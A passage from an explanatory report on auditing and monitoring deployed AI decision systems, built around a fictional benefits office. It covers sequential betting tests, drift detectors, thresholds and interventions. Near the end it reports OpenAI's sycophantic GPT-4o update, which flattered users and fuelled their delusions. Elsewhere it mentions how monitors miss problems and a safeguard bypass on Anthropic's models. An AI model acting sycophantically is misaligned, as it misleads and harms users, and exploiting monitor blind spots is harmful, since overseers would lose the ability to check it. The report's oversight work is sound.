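This works because nobody can make a fair game profitable on average by choosing when to stop. Suppose the system is working properly and the auditor plans to stop at £20. Let q be the chance of ever reaching that amount. Whatever rule the auditor uses to decide when to stop, their average money is still at most £1. But the auditor finishes with at least £20 in a share q of all possible runs, so the average is at least 20q. Therefore 20q can't be more than 1, and q can't be more than 5%. Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. It holds whether the office checks once a year or after every file, and whether it stops early because of a holiday or because the results look bad.

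How quickly does the auditor get rich if the share of wrong refusals really has risen to 45%? Since the money multiplies, it's easiest to work with logarithms. The average growth per refusal is

0.45 × ln(1.31) + 0.55 × ln(0.84) ≈ 0.024

The money reaches £20 when its logarithm has grown by ln(20) = 3.0, which takes about 3.0 / 0.024 = 125 refusals. For an α of 1% the auditor needs £100, and the same calculation gives about 190 refusals. The real averages are a few cases higher because the money usually overshoots the target. At 100 refusals a week, the alarm at 5% would typically come in the second week, compared with four weeks for the control chart. The time varies a lot by chance, though, and some runs would take more than three weeks.

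A test planned in advance for a single date would need about 130 refusals to catch the same rise four times out of five, so being able to look at any time adds surprisingly little to the number of cases the auditor needs. Collecting the cases is the greater burden. American states re-examine 450 refusals of unemployment benefits a year, or about nine a week, so 125 cases would take more than three months.

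The guarantee holds only if the auditor fixes each bet before opening the file and draws the files at random. It also covers only the claim that the auditor wrote down. If the true normal share is 38% and the office measured 34.4% because its first sample was small, an alarm would be correct but would not show that anything had changed. Li handles this by testing whether quality has fallen more than a fixed margin below the measured baseline.

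The size of the bet also matters. The multipliers of 1.31 and 0.84 suit a rise to 45%. If the share rose only to 39%, the money would tend to shrink, and the alarm might never go off. Most recent methods therefore adjust each bet using the results so far.

### After a long quiet period

Betting from a single starting date also makes the auditor slow to detect a problem that begins later. In each week when all is well, the auditor's money typically shrinks to about a tenth. After ten good weeks, less than a billionth of a pound is left. If the share of wrong refusals then jumped to 45%, the auditor would need about 11 weeks to reach £20.

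The usual remedy is to start a new bet every week. There are two ways to pay for it:

- The auditor can divide the original £1 among all future weeks, putting £1/2 on the first, £1/6 on the second, £1/12 on the third and so on. These amounts add up to £1, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5%. A change in week 11 would then take between three and four weeks to detect.
- The auditor can put a full £1 on every week and raise the alarm when the total reaches some higher amount. With an alarm at £520, the average time to a false alarm is at least 520 weeks, or ten years, and a rise to 45% would take two to three weeks to detect. But over a long enough period a false alarm becomes almost certain.

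*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses the first method to monitor calibration, starting a new bet with every case. For each case, it computes how much probability the model had placed on outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the model is calibrated, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor bets that their pattern will change, and it doesn't need a clean reference period to start from.

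In 10,000 simulated runs with an artificial data stream, Farran's method raised a false alarm in 3.8%, within the promised 5%. The alarm took an average of 77 cases after an abrupt change, 189 after a gradual one, and 1,919 after one that began in a small region of the data and spread. ADWIN, an established detector, was faster in all three situations (27, 27 and 115 cases) and had fewer false alarms, at 0.9%. Farran argues that the 0.9% applies only to a stream of 2,500 cases, and that ADWIN's false alarms accumulate as the stream gets longer. That matters to an office that will run its system for years, but for a three-month pilot ADWIN looks like the better choice. Four other common detectors, used with their default settings, gave false alarms in about 90% of runs or more.

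Farran's monitor reports any change in calibration, including an improvement, but it does not flag a system that has always been overconfident, because nothing has changed. The office's own example has the same flaw, since "All is well" in that example means that a third of all refusals are wrong.

### Finding out what changed

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the change may not be in the system. Suppose the office runs a publicity campaign about the income rules, and the share of ineligible claims falls from 12% to 8%. The system still detects 70% of them and still wrongly refuses 5% of eligible people. Yet the share of its refusals that are wrong rises from 34% to 45%, because there are fewer ineligible claimants to refuse. This rise would trigger an alarm even though the system has no fault to repair.

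Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, deals with this problem in mortgages. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance and pay off their loans early. A model's forecasts of early repayment are then too low for everyone, but its scores may still be as good as before at showing which loans will be repaid first. Xu therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only whether they came from the loans with high scores, so the overall level of repayment cancels out of the mathematics. The benefits office could similarly ask whether the eight ineligible claimants in a sample of 100 were the ones the system had rated most likely to be ineligible.

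Xu tested the method on loan records from Freddie Mac, an American mortgage company, from 1999 to 2025. The monthly AUC, which many banks watch on a dashboard, varied a good deal, but simulations in which the link between scores and repayments never changed reproduced 78% of that variation in the earlier years and 70% in the later ones, with wide margins of error. Most of the movement was therefore probably no reason to act. In the data from 2016 onwards, the monitor for the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018 for both a yearly retrained model and a frozen one, while the main monitor for the link never did. A bank could have corrected the level and kept the scores. However, a different rule, which restarts every month, did signal in April 2018 that the link had weakened in the frozen model.

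This precision makes detection slower. In a simulation where the link weakened badly, a version of the monitor with monthly restarts took a median of 45 months to detect the change, compared with 16 months for a CUSUM chart. The CUSUM chart also raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the level had moved, but relying on the slower monitor could leave a bad model in use for nearly four years.

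*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two monitors to distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the right answers. The main monitor ranks each new case's prediction error against those of earlier cases and tests whether the ranks are evenly spread. A secondary monitor tracks only the inputs. If the inputs change mildly, the method gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones and continues without an alarm. If the inputs change too much for this, both monitors react. If only the main monitor reacts, the right answers for the same inputs have probably changed, as they would after a new income rule.

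On three public datasets, the main monitor detected a harmful change after 116, 190 and 173 cases on average. An earlier method that tracked the error rate directly needed 537, 603 and 803. The monitor was just as fast without the reweighting, but the reweighting prevents harmless changes in the inputs from setting off the alarm. The researchers corrected their main theorem after publication because the original left out an assumption, but the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

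Both methods need the right answers, which often arrive late. In the meantime, many companies have an AI judge mark the output. A change in the marks may then come from the judge instead of the product, because the judge's developer may update it without telling anyone. Li adds a fixed set of human-labelled cases, which the current judge marks again at regular intervals. A decline in the product can't affect how the judge marks these old cases, so if those marks shift, the judge has changed. With 200 such cases, one of them re-marked for every five new items, the method detected a real version change of a Google model in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. When the scoring prompt was made stricter, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset.

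The results were much worse with only 50 cases, re-marked a quarter as often. In a test with an artificially harsher judge, the method attributed the lower marks to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The benefits office could use a few hundred claims that experienced caseworkers have already decided, but it would have to pay for the judge to keep marking them.

### Betting on the gap between groups

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply the same idea to fairness. At the benefits office, the auditor would take one eligible claimant from each group at a time. Let a be 1 if the system wrongly refused the person from group A and 0 if it didn't, and let b be the same for group B. The auditor's money is multiplied by

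1 + λ(b − a)

where λ (lambda) is the size of the bet, between −½ and ½, which the auditor updates after every pair. If both groups face the same wrongful refusal rate, b − a averages zero and the bet is fair. If B's rate is higher, a positive λ makes money.

Suppose the rates are 5% in A and 15% in B. An auditor who made the best bet from the start would reach £20 after about 105 pairs. A random sample of 100 claims a week contains about 16 eligible people from B, so this would take nearly seven weeks. If B's rate were only 7%, it would take about 1,700 pairs, or two years. A real auditor would need longer, because they have to learn the best bet along the way.

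Chugg and colleagues also allow the auditor to sample some people more often than others and correct for it. If the office re-examined 50 eligible claimants from each group every week, the two years would fall to about eight months. The method can continue when the provider retrains the model or the population changes. They tried it on credit, census and insurance data.

Comparing refusal rates among all claimants would be faster, because it would use every claim and wouldn't require knowing who was eligible. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) found the same in its experiments, where restricting the comparison to cases with the same true outcome left fewer cases to use. But the faster test measures a different kind of fairness, which the benefits system already fails because of its base rates.

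### What to log

None of these methods works if the office didn't record the right things at the time. For every claim, the log needs the date, the versions of the model, its instructions and the benefit rules it consulted, and one claim number that the provider, the model's developer and the office all use. Rao and colleagues report that logs in separate systems are hard to bring together. Beyond that, each domain needs its own entries:

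- Decision quality: the documents as the system received them, its recommendation and stated probability, the final decision, and any later correction. The log should also show whether the correction came from a random sample or an appeal, because appeals are not a random selection of mistakes.
- Fairness: the claimant's group, or a note that the claimant didn't give it, in a separate file that few people can open.
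- Privacy: every item of personal data that an agent sent, with the recipient and the purpose, and every deletion date.
- Human control: when the caseworker opened the file and which documents they read, whether they reversed the recommendation, how they did on planted errors, and the dates of any appeal and payment.

Several workshop participants asked how to review logs without invading people's privacy. A running bet helps a little because the auditor needs only the current amount and a few totals to continue it. The office can therefore delete a claimant's group label after counting the case, but then nobody can recalculate the result from the beginning.

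Even the amount can reveal whether a particular person's refusal was wrong. If the office published it after every refusal, anyone could see whether it had been multiplied by 1.31 or 0.84. Csillag and Mesquita multiply the amount by a random factor before release. Ordinary random noise could push the average above 1, and Ville's inequality would no longer hold, so they bias the noise downwards. This slows the alarm slightly, but the delay matters less as cases accumulate.

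Some AI use is never logged. Rao and colleagues note that staff who have an approved AI tool may still ask an outside chatbot work questions on their own. If a caseworker pastes a medical letter into one, the office's records will show no problem.

### Where monitoring is slow or blind

Sampling hardly ever finds rare harms. Suppose the system puts one claimant's bank details into another's letter once in 10,000 letters. A reviewer who reads 100 letters a week would see one of these errors about once every two years. The office would do better to have a simple program check every letter for account numbers that don't belong to the addressee.

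An overall average can hide a problem in a small group. If the wrongful refusal rate rose from 5% to 30% among 100 eligible people who share some trait, the overall rate among the 8,800 eligible claimants would rise only from 5.0% to 5.3%. In an experiment by Li, quality fell mildly in a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, however much the researcher spent on it, while one that watched each topic separately did. But watching more groups requires more evidence from each one. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% with 20 groups, the auditor has to wait until one of them reaches £400 instead of £20, which takes about twice as many cases from that group.

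Human oversight is also slow to monitor, because the auditor measures it by planting errors and counting how many the caseworkers catch. If their catch rate fell from 11% to 5%, the auditor would need about 130 planted errors to detect the drop, which would take 13 weeks at ten errors a week.

A monitor can miss a decline that began before monitoring did. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied how models' answers get worse as a conversation grows longer. The decline began with the first turn, so the monitors' baselines already included it, and the best monitor detected only 6.7% of later changes. When the researchers removed this early decline and left only the drift they had scheduled, a CUSUM rule developed on one model detected the drift in 6 of 18 conversations with a second model and 1 of 18 with a third. An office that replaces its model should therefore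 measure the baseline again and check it against an outside standard.

Monitoring also depends on harm leaving a record. Participants in the NIST workshops said that incident tracking relies heavily on news coverage, and that people ignore feedback forms unless they are unhappy. In the benefits office, a random sample of claim files can include a refused claimant who didn't appeal, but not someone whom the chatbot talked out of applying, because that person has no file. To find these people, the office would have to look beyond its own claims, for example by asking a random sample of chatbot users whether they applied and, if they didn't, checking whether they were eligible.

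## Setting the thresholds that trigger intervention

Monitoring can show the benefits office that its wrongful refusal rate has probably risen above the 6% limit, but not whether that limit was sensible or whether crossing it calls for a second reader or for switching the system off. The office should answer both questions before it has any bad results to explain.

### Four ways to choose the number

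A threshold is easiest to defend when a legislature has already set it. In America's Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food aid, states decide who qualifies and the federal government pays for all the benefits. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) explains that this will change in October 2027. A state will then pay 5% of its benefits if its payment error rate is at least 6%, 10% if the rate is at least 8%, and 15% if it is at least 10%. These limits are public in advance, and no state can choose its own. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026), which runs the programme, puts the national error rate at 10.62%, and only nine states are below 6%.

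A legal limit is only useful if its measure reflects the harm, and this one does so poorly. States with error rates above 13.32% pay nothing until the 2029 fiscal year or later, so the worst performers are exempt at first. KCUR's *States may soon owe millions of dollars for SNAP* (2026) attributes this exemption to the need for Senate votes. The rate also covers only overpayments and underpayments to people in the programme, not households that a state wrongly turned away. A benefits office that copied the measure would track its 360 wrongful payments and ignore its 440 wrongful refusals.

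The office could instead require the system to do at least as well as what it replaced. Caseworkers on their own wrongly refused 250 of the 8,800 eligible people, or 2.8%, so the limit would be 2.8% instead of 6%. The system wrongly refuses 5%, and 3.75% after caseworkers review its refusals, so it fails either way. With this rule, the office doesn't have to decide how much harm is acceptable. But the rule assumes that the old way was good enough. New Mexico got 45% of its refusals about past earnings wrong in 2020, and a system that did equally badly there would pass. The rule also assumes that someone measured the old way before the system replaced it.

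A third method is to compare how bad the two mistakes are. Doctors do this with decision curve analysis, which *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) illustrates with prostate cancer. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower, must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, a minister who would have the benefits office refuse only claims that are at least 80% likely to be ineligible must regard refusing an eligible claim as four times as bad as paying an ineligible one.

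The weak assumption is that somebody can state the ratio and has the right to do so. Claimants would probably choose a higher ratio than the minister. Vickers and colleagues partly avoid this problem by repeating the calculation for every ratio a reasonable person might hold and checking whether the answer changes. For the benefits system, every ratio above the break-even of 1.9 gives the same answer, so people who disagree about whether the ratio should be 3 or 10 can still agree that the office shouldn't act on the system's refusals without review.

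Finally, the office may decide that some events must never happen, such as a claimant's medical letter reaching an employer. An absolute ban protects individuals whose injuries would count for little if harms and benefits were added up, since the hours saved on 10,000 claims could outweigh one person's exposed diagnosis. But it assumes that a working system can prevent every such event. If one letter in 10,000 contains someone else's bank details and the office sends 10,000 letters a month, there is a 63% chance of at least one leak in any given month. Caseworkers also put letters in the wrong envelopes, so suspending the system after each leak might not reduce the number of leaks.

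Testing can't establish that a failure will never happen. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many tests without a single failure a regulator needs before allowing a model's release. It assumes the regulator thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator then needs 915 clean tests if an unsafe model fails once in 100 tries, 9,204 if it fails once in 1,000, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000. A threshold of "never" therefore makes more sense as a rule about what the office does after a failure than as a promise that no failure will occur.

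### How likely a breach has to be

The office rarely knows for certain that the system has breached a threshold, because it re-examines only a sample of claims. It has to decide how probable a breach must be before it acts. Call that probability p. Let C be the cost of acting when nothing is wrong, and L the loss from failing to act when something is. Acting costs C with probability 1 − p, and doing nothing costs L with probability p, so acting is better when

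pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, and therefore

p > C/(C + L)

This applies the rule for refusing a claim to the whole system. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula for computer security alerts instead of the usual 50% cutoff.

How probable a breach must be to justify intervention depends on the intervention. At ten minutes per claim, second readings of the refusals take 213 hours a month, while a suspension requires staff to decide every claim by hand, which takes 1,667 hours and delays many payments. Suppose that, with the delays included, a needless suspension does nine times as much harm as a needless month of second readings, and that a month of undetected breach does as much harm as a needless suspension. Starting second readings is then justified when the probability of a breach reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10%,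 and suspension is justified at 9/(9 + 9), or 50%.

The next step is to estimate how likely a breach is after an alarm. Suppose the system breaches its threshold in 2% of months, and the monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those months and in 5% of the others. Among 1,000 offices like this one, 20 have a breach this month, and 19 of those get an alarm. Of the 980 offices without a breach, 49 also get an alarm. Only 19 of the 68 alarms (28%) are real, so an alarm justifies the second readings but not a suspension.

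The 28% comes mostly from how rare breaches are, and it changes a great deal if they become more common:

| Chance of a breach before the alarm | Chance of a breach after the alarm | Second readings (10%) | Suspension (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.7% | No | No |
| 2% | 28% | Yes | No |
| 20% | 83% | Yes | Yes |

An office can't measure its own 2% chance of a breach well, since it might take years to see one, but it does know when a breach is more likely. In the month after the provider replaces the underlying model or parliament changes the income rules, 20% may be more realistic, and an alarm that would normally bring in second readers could justify stopping the system.

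The office can also draw a fresh sample after the first alarm. A second alarm raises the chance of a breach from 28% to 88%, which is enough for suspension, while a clean sample brings it back down to 2%. This is a good reason to use graded triggers, with a minor step and an immediate re-check after the first alarm and a major step only after confirmation. The re-check has to use new files, because re-reading an unlucky sample would repeat the false alarm.

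L should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If the second readers catch all the wrongful refusals, the 10% rule still applies. If they catch 11%, as the caseworkers did in the earlier test, L falls from 9 to about 1, and the probability of a breach needed to justify action rises to 50%. An alarm that is correct 28% of the time would no longer justify the second readings.

*RESCUE* (2026) found a similar problem in robotics. It tested monitors, which are programs that raise an alarm when a robot's task seems to be going wrong, and counted the cost of the response to each alarm. The main tests used robots that were already good at their tasks, and did not show that any monitor cost less than never intervening. When each alarm threshold was set to minimise that cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new data. Changing the response to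 the same alarm could improve the results, but not always enough to make the monitor worth having. A monitor's detection rate alone is therefore a poor reason to install it.

### Rates and single events

Drug trials have long required similar decisions. In many trials, a data monitoring committee of outside experts reviews the results while patients are still joining and advises the sponsor (the company or institution running the trial) on whether to continue. According to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, some harms are recognisable from one case. If a patient on a new drug develops Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and severe skin reaction, doctors may be able to judge from that case alone whether the drug caused it. But some older patients will have heart attacks without the drug, so only a comparison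 of rates between the treated and untreated groups can show whether the drug causes more of them.

Caseworkers also make wrongful refusals, so one by the AI system proves very little. The office needs a trigger based on the rate of wrongful refusals. A letter containing a stranger's bank details is much stronger evidence of a fault, so a single one should trigger intervention.

A rate trigger also needs a minimum sample. The benefits system reaches a wrongful refusal rate of 6% when about 41% of its refusals are wrong, up from the usual 34%. Here is how often the office would measure a rate above 6% by bad luck alone, with the system still at 5%:

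| Refusals re-examined | Chance of a false breach |
|---|---|
| 25 | 21% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 400 | 0.2% |

A minimum of 400 re-examined refusals seems reasonable, and at 100 a week the office would reach it each month. But an office could avoid the trigger by re-examining only 399, so the rule should say what happens if the sample falls short. The office could pool two months of data or, if the shortfall is its own fault, treat the month as a breach.

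Thresholds also need to be tested on past data. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that tracks two trust scores while people use an AI tool for hiring, financial or legal decisions, and intervenes when the scores differ by more than a set limit. The designers chose limits between 0.06 and 0.08, but the typical difference turned out to be 0.148. With these limits, the system would have intervened at 103 of 144 points (71.5%). The designers also set the strictest limit for legal decisions, which they considered the riskiest, but these had the lowest intervention rate because the score differences were smaller. A short test on past records would have revealed both problems.

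Some widely used thresholds have never been checked this way. Financial firms often treat a population stability index (a measure of how much the data have shifted) above 0.2 as a significant change, but Solozobov notes that this rule of thumb has no known error rate.

A different safeguard, a tolerance, keeps trivial errors out of the rate. In SNAP, errors of $58 or less generally don't count under USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). The benefits office could use a tolerance for underpayments, but it would hardly suit refusals, where the claimant loses the whole benefit.

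### One level for stopping and another for restarting

If the office starts second readings above 6% and ends them below 6%, a system whose true rate is exactly 6% will cross the line about every other month, and staff will be moved on and off the work by chance. Using separate levels for starting and ending prevents this. For instance, second readings could start above 6% and end only after two months in a row below 5.5%. With 400 refusals a month, a system still at 6% would meet the condition for ending less than 1% of the time, while one back at 5% would meet it about 86% of the time.

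It also seems right for the office to add extra review on a fairly weak signal but require strong evidence before removing it. FDA similarly considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to end a clinical trial early for harm than for benefit.

A suspended system produces no recommendations to measure, so the office has to run it in the background on claims that caseworkers decide without seeing its output. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that rules for stopping AI systems almost entirely neglect how to restart them. It gives one example of a structured reopening, in which access to Anthropic's models was restored in stages, the last on 1 July 2026, after the company had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated way around its safeguards.

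### Deciding in advance, and who may say no

An office that sets its limit after a bad month is likely to find reasons to call that month unusual. For this reason, the FDA wants a clinical trial's monitoring committee to have its charter in place before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient joins. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, also recommends stating who will see those results and who makes the final decision to stop the trial. AI companies are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework that promises to pause development "when necessary" without specifying what would make it necessary.

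Thresholds set in advance can leave room for judgment. *Tranexamic acid for the prevention of postpartum bleeding in women with anaemia*, the plan for a drug trial, uses a difference of three standard errors as a guide. Chance alone produces a difference at least that large about 0.3% of the time. The plan sets a higher threshold for a subgroup, and states that no purely mathematical rule can define proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, the protocol of a British trial on preventing blood clots after vein treatment, the committee can stop the trial for avoidable harm even if no statistical criterion is met, but a separate steering committee has to endorse the decision.

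Judgement works in drug trials partly because the people exercising it have no stake in the drug. The manager who bought the benefits system and the company that provides it both have a stake. It would be sensible to make the less disruptive steps automatic and leave suspension to two or three named people who neither bought nor run the system. They would have, say, two working days to decide, and the system would stop if they didn't.

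Somebody also needs the power to waive a trigger, because a rule written in advance may make no sense during a flood or a payroll strike. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) offers a useful description of who that should be. It calls for "effective challenge" from people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. Banks choose their own performance thresholds, and a model that drifts outside them may need an output adjustment, recalibration or a complete rebuild. The guidance has limited force, since a bank faces no criticism solely for ignoring it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a system like the one at the benefits office.

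Whoever grants a waiver should publish the reason and set an end date for the waiver, perhaps 30 days later. A second waiver for the same trigger should need approval from someone more senior. Otherwise the office could waive the rule every month and never have to follow it.

### An illustrative set of triggers

The table below is an illustration. All the numbers are invented for the fictional office, and a real office would need its own.

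| Domain | Trigger | Evidence needed | Action | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | Wrongful refusal rate above 6% | 400 re-examined refusals | Second caseworker reads every refusal, and the office draws a fresh sample | Rate is below 5.5% two months in a row |
| Decision quality | Fresh sample also above 6% | 400 more refusals | System stops recommending refusals | Rate is below 5.5% for two months in the background |
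| Fairness | Wrongful refusal rates in A and B more than 2 points apart | 200 re-examined refusals from each group | Staff look for the cause and send all claims of that kind to a caseworker | Gap is below 1 point two months in a row |
| Privacy | One claimant's data reaches the wrong person | One confirmed case | Automatic letters stop the same day | A program that checks every letter catches planted mistakes |
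| Privacy | Audit's floor on ε is above the provider's promise | Planted training records | Office rejects that version of the model | Provider finds the fault and a new audit finds no breach |
| Human control | Caseworkers catch fewer than half of planted errors | 100 planted errors | Fewer claims per caseworker, and review no longer counts as a safeguard | Caseworkers catch over 60% in two tests |
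| Human control | A refusal goes out without a caseworker's decision | One confirmed case | All refusals stop the same day | Office has fixed and tested the cause |

The planted-error trigger would fire on the first day, because the caseworkers catch 11% of the planted errors. The first action in the table relies on a second caseworker, so the office would have to improve its reviewing before it could use second readings to respond to any other trigger.

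Organisations should also review these thresholds over time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that they record how many false alarms and missed problems they will tolerate, count the alarms they get, and recalibrate their thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes to the system.

### When the domains conflict

Meeting one domain's threshold can make it harder to meet another's. The fairness check depends on group labels, but deleting those labels would be better for privacy. The office can protect the labels by publishing only group totals with random noise added, though the noise distorts small groups' totals most. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives an example in which a group of 100 people gets ten times as much relative noise as a group of 10,000, which makes comparisons between the groups less reliable.

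How much this matters depends on the size of the groups and the method. If the office adds the standard noise for an ε of 1 to its count of wrongful refusals, the published count will be within 3 of the true one 95% of the time. For the 1,600 eligible people in group B, an error of 3 changes the rate by 0.2 points, which is small next to the sampling error of 1.1 points. For a subgroup of 100 people, it changes the rate by 3 points, on top of a sampling error of about 4. So the office can publish noisy figures for A and B with almost no loss of accuracy, but should probably not publish monthly figures for the subgroup.

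Noise added during training is a harder problem. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that differentially private training kept a model accurate for large groups while its accuracy for some underrepresented groups fell to nearly zero. The model has few examples from a small group, and the noise can drown out what it learns from them. Group B could lose accuracy in this way. Leaving out the noise could instead weaken Group B's privacy, because *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) cites research by Chang and Shokri showing that minority groups are more exposed to membership inference.

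The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) reviews studies that found unequal losses even with slight imbalances between groups and loose privacy guarantees. It also reviews one that concluded developers can avoid these losses by tuning the training settings specifically for private training. Before accepting that privacy and fairness conflict, the office should ask the provider whether it did that tuning, and request the error rates of both groups with and without the noise.

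Human control can also conflict with the other domains. Caseworkers who reverse refusals at random add errors, and those who listen more to claimants who phone can create a gap between groups A and B that the software didn't have. If a trigger increases human review, the office should measure errors and group gaps in both the software's recommendations and the final decisions.

### One score or several minimum standards

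Auditors could combine the results from all four domains into a single score. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) proposes something similar, a composite function that places a system in a state such as "monitored", "restricted" or "critical", with people still making the decisions. A single score is easy to report and track over time, and its weights make the trade-offs explicit.

When scores are averaged across domains, a good result in one can offset a terrible result in another. If the benefits system scored 90 out of 100 on decision quality, fairness and human control but 20 on privacy, its average would be 72.5, and it would pass with a required score of 70. The high fairness score does not help the claimants whose medical letters went to their employers. SNAP's error rate has a milder version of this problem because it adds overpayments and underpayments together. A state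 can improve its rate by cutting overpayments while underpaying just as many families as before.

Separate minimum standards prevent this. Lam and colleagues' criterion audit uses them, requiring a system to satisfy every criterion. But false failures add up, so four independent tests that each fail 5% of good systems would together fail about 19% of them. Some standards also can't be met together. For example, no realistic system has both equal wrongful refusal rates and equal precision for A and B.

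Minimum standards are better than a weighted score for deciding whether a system may run, because nobody should have to accept a leak of their personal data in exchange for more accurate decisions about other people. A weighted score is a reasonable way to choose between systems that meet all the minimum standards.

### Gaming the threshold

SNAP strongly supports the common objection that people will work on the number instead of the problem. The Justice Department's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* describes a settlement in which the state admitted that, on a consultant's advice, it had biased its own error checks. Its staff discouraged people from cooperating in order to drop cases with errors, asked leading questions, and gave cases with errors extra scrutiny in the hope of overturning the errors. The state collected unearned federal bonuses for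 three years. The Justice Department alleged that several states manipulated their error rates on the same consultant's advice between 2008 and 2013.

The benefits office could do this without lying. Suppose that reviewers mark 137 of 400 sampled refusals as wrong, and the office sends only those 137 for a second opinion. If the second reviewer overturns one in ten of those findings, the measured wrongful refusal rate falls from 5% to 4.5%, even though claimants are treated no better. The remedy is to re-check the same share of refusals marked right as of those marked wrong. It would be better still if an outsider drew the sample and hired the reviewers, so that the office has no part in measuring its own performance.

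Metrics should also come in pairs. An office can cut its wrongful refusal rate to zero by paying everyone, so it needs a limit on wrongful payments as well. Nobody should gain by doing worse. The Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* cites reporting from New Mexico and a whistleblower's allegation in Maryland as signs that exempting error rates above 13.32% from the new penalties may tempt officials to keep their rates high. Cato is a libertarian think tank that wants to keep the penalties.

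Pressure from a threshold can also produce real improvement. The Cato Institute reports that 38 states and the District of Columbia have lower preliminary error rates for 2026 than for 2025. Arizona's fell from 10.80% to 6.48% after the state began continuously checking incomes against employers' wage data. The states reported these figures themselves and USDA hasn't verified them, and after Wisconsin that is a reason for caution. But dropping thresholds altogether would only make gaming harder to detect. Officials who rely on general impressions can be just as biased, and investigators would have no agreed measure to prove it.

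People subject to a threshold can also try to change it. In December 2026, members of Congress were negotiating a delay of up to two years to the SNAP penalties. There may be good reasons for such a delay, or for the benefits office to raise its limit from 6% to 7%. If the office raises its limit, it should publish the reasons and keep reporting for at least a year whether the system would have met the old one.

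## What to do when a trigger fires

Suppose the benefits office's wrongful refusal rate goes above 6% and a fresh sample confirms it. The office has to intervene, but most interventions work only if someone prepared them months earlier. It can't return to last month's version of the system if nobody kept a copy, and caseworkers can't take over if there are too few.

### From extra checks to redress

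This table starts with the steps that are mildest and easiest to undo.

| Intervention | What the office needs beforehand | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| More sampling | Experienced caseworkers with spare hours | Mistakes continue while the office counts them |
| Full human review | Reviewers whose catch rate the office has measured | Payments slow down, and reviewers reverse some correct refusals |
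| Narrower use | A way to recognise the affected claims and send them elsewhere | People outside the system may wait longer |
| Rollback to an earlier version | A stored copy of everything that made up that version | Old faults return |
| Suspension | Enough staff to decide every claim by hand | Long delays, and the caseworkers' own mistakes |
| Withdrawal | A contract that lets the office leave and keep its logs | The old process returns, perhaps with worse faults |
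| Redress for past decisions | Records of who was affected and by which version | Money goes to the wrong people while the right ones wait |

Redress comes last because money is hard to take back once the office has paid it. But the office should start redress as soon as it confirms a fault, because the other steps don't help people it has already refused.

More sampling does little harm if it is quick. At half an hour per file, reviewing 400 fresh decisions takes 200 hours, which five people can finish in a week. At a wrongful refusal rate of 6%, the system would recommend refusing about 120 eligible people that week, about 20 more than usual.

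Narrowing the system's use can reduce one unfair gap between groups but create another. Suppose the office sends everyone who works for cash to caseworkers, who take three weeks instead of a day. Cash work is more common in group B, so the average wait grows much more for that group.

A rollback requires restoring the old model along with its instructions, its settings and the documents it searched. The provider may no longer be able to rent that model from its developer. If the income rules have changed since, the old version will apply the old rules. A rollback also won't help if the error rate rose because the mix of claimants changed, since last month's version would make the same mistakes.

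If the office suspends the system, it will need about ten people to decide every claim by hand. If it has kept only two caseworkers, they will need five months to decide one month's claims, and the suspension will harm the 8,800 eligible people far more than the fault. The office should therefore check that it has enough staff before it makes suspension the response to a trigger.

### OpenAI rolls back a flattering model

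OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

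OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before launch. Tests of maths, coding and conversation generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which measured ratings and usage among a small number of users. But some of the in-house experts who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and its published rules for its models discouraged it, but none of its launch tests measured it, so in audit terms it had a criterion but no metric. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the test results despite the experts' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

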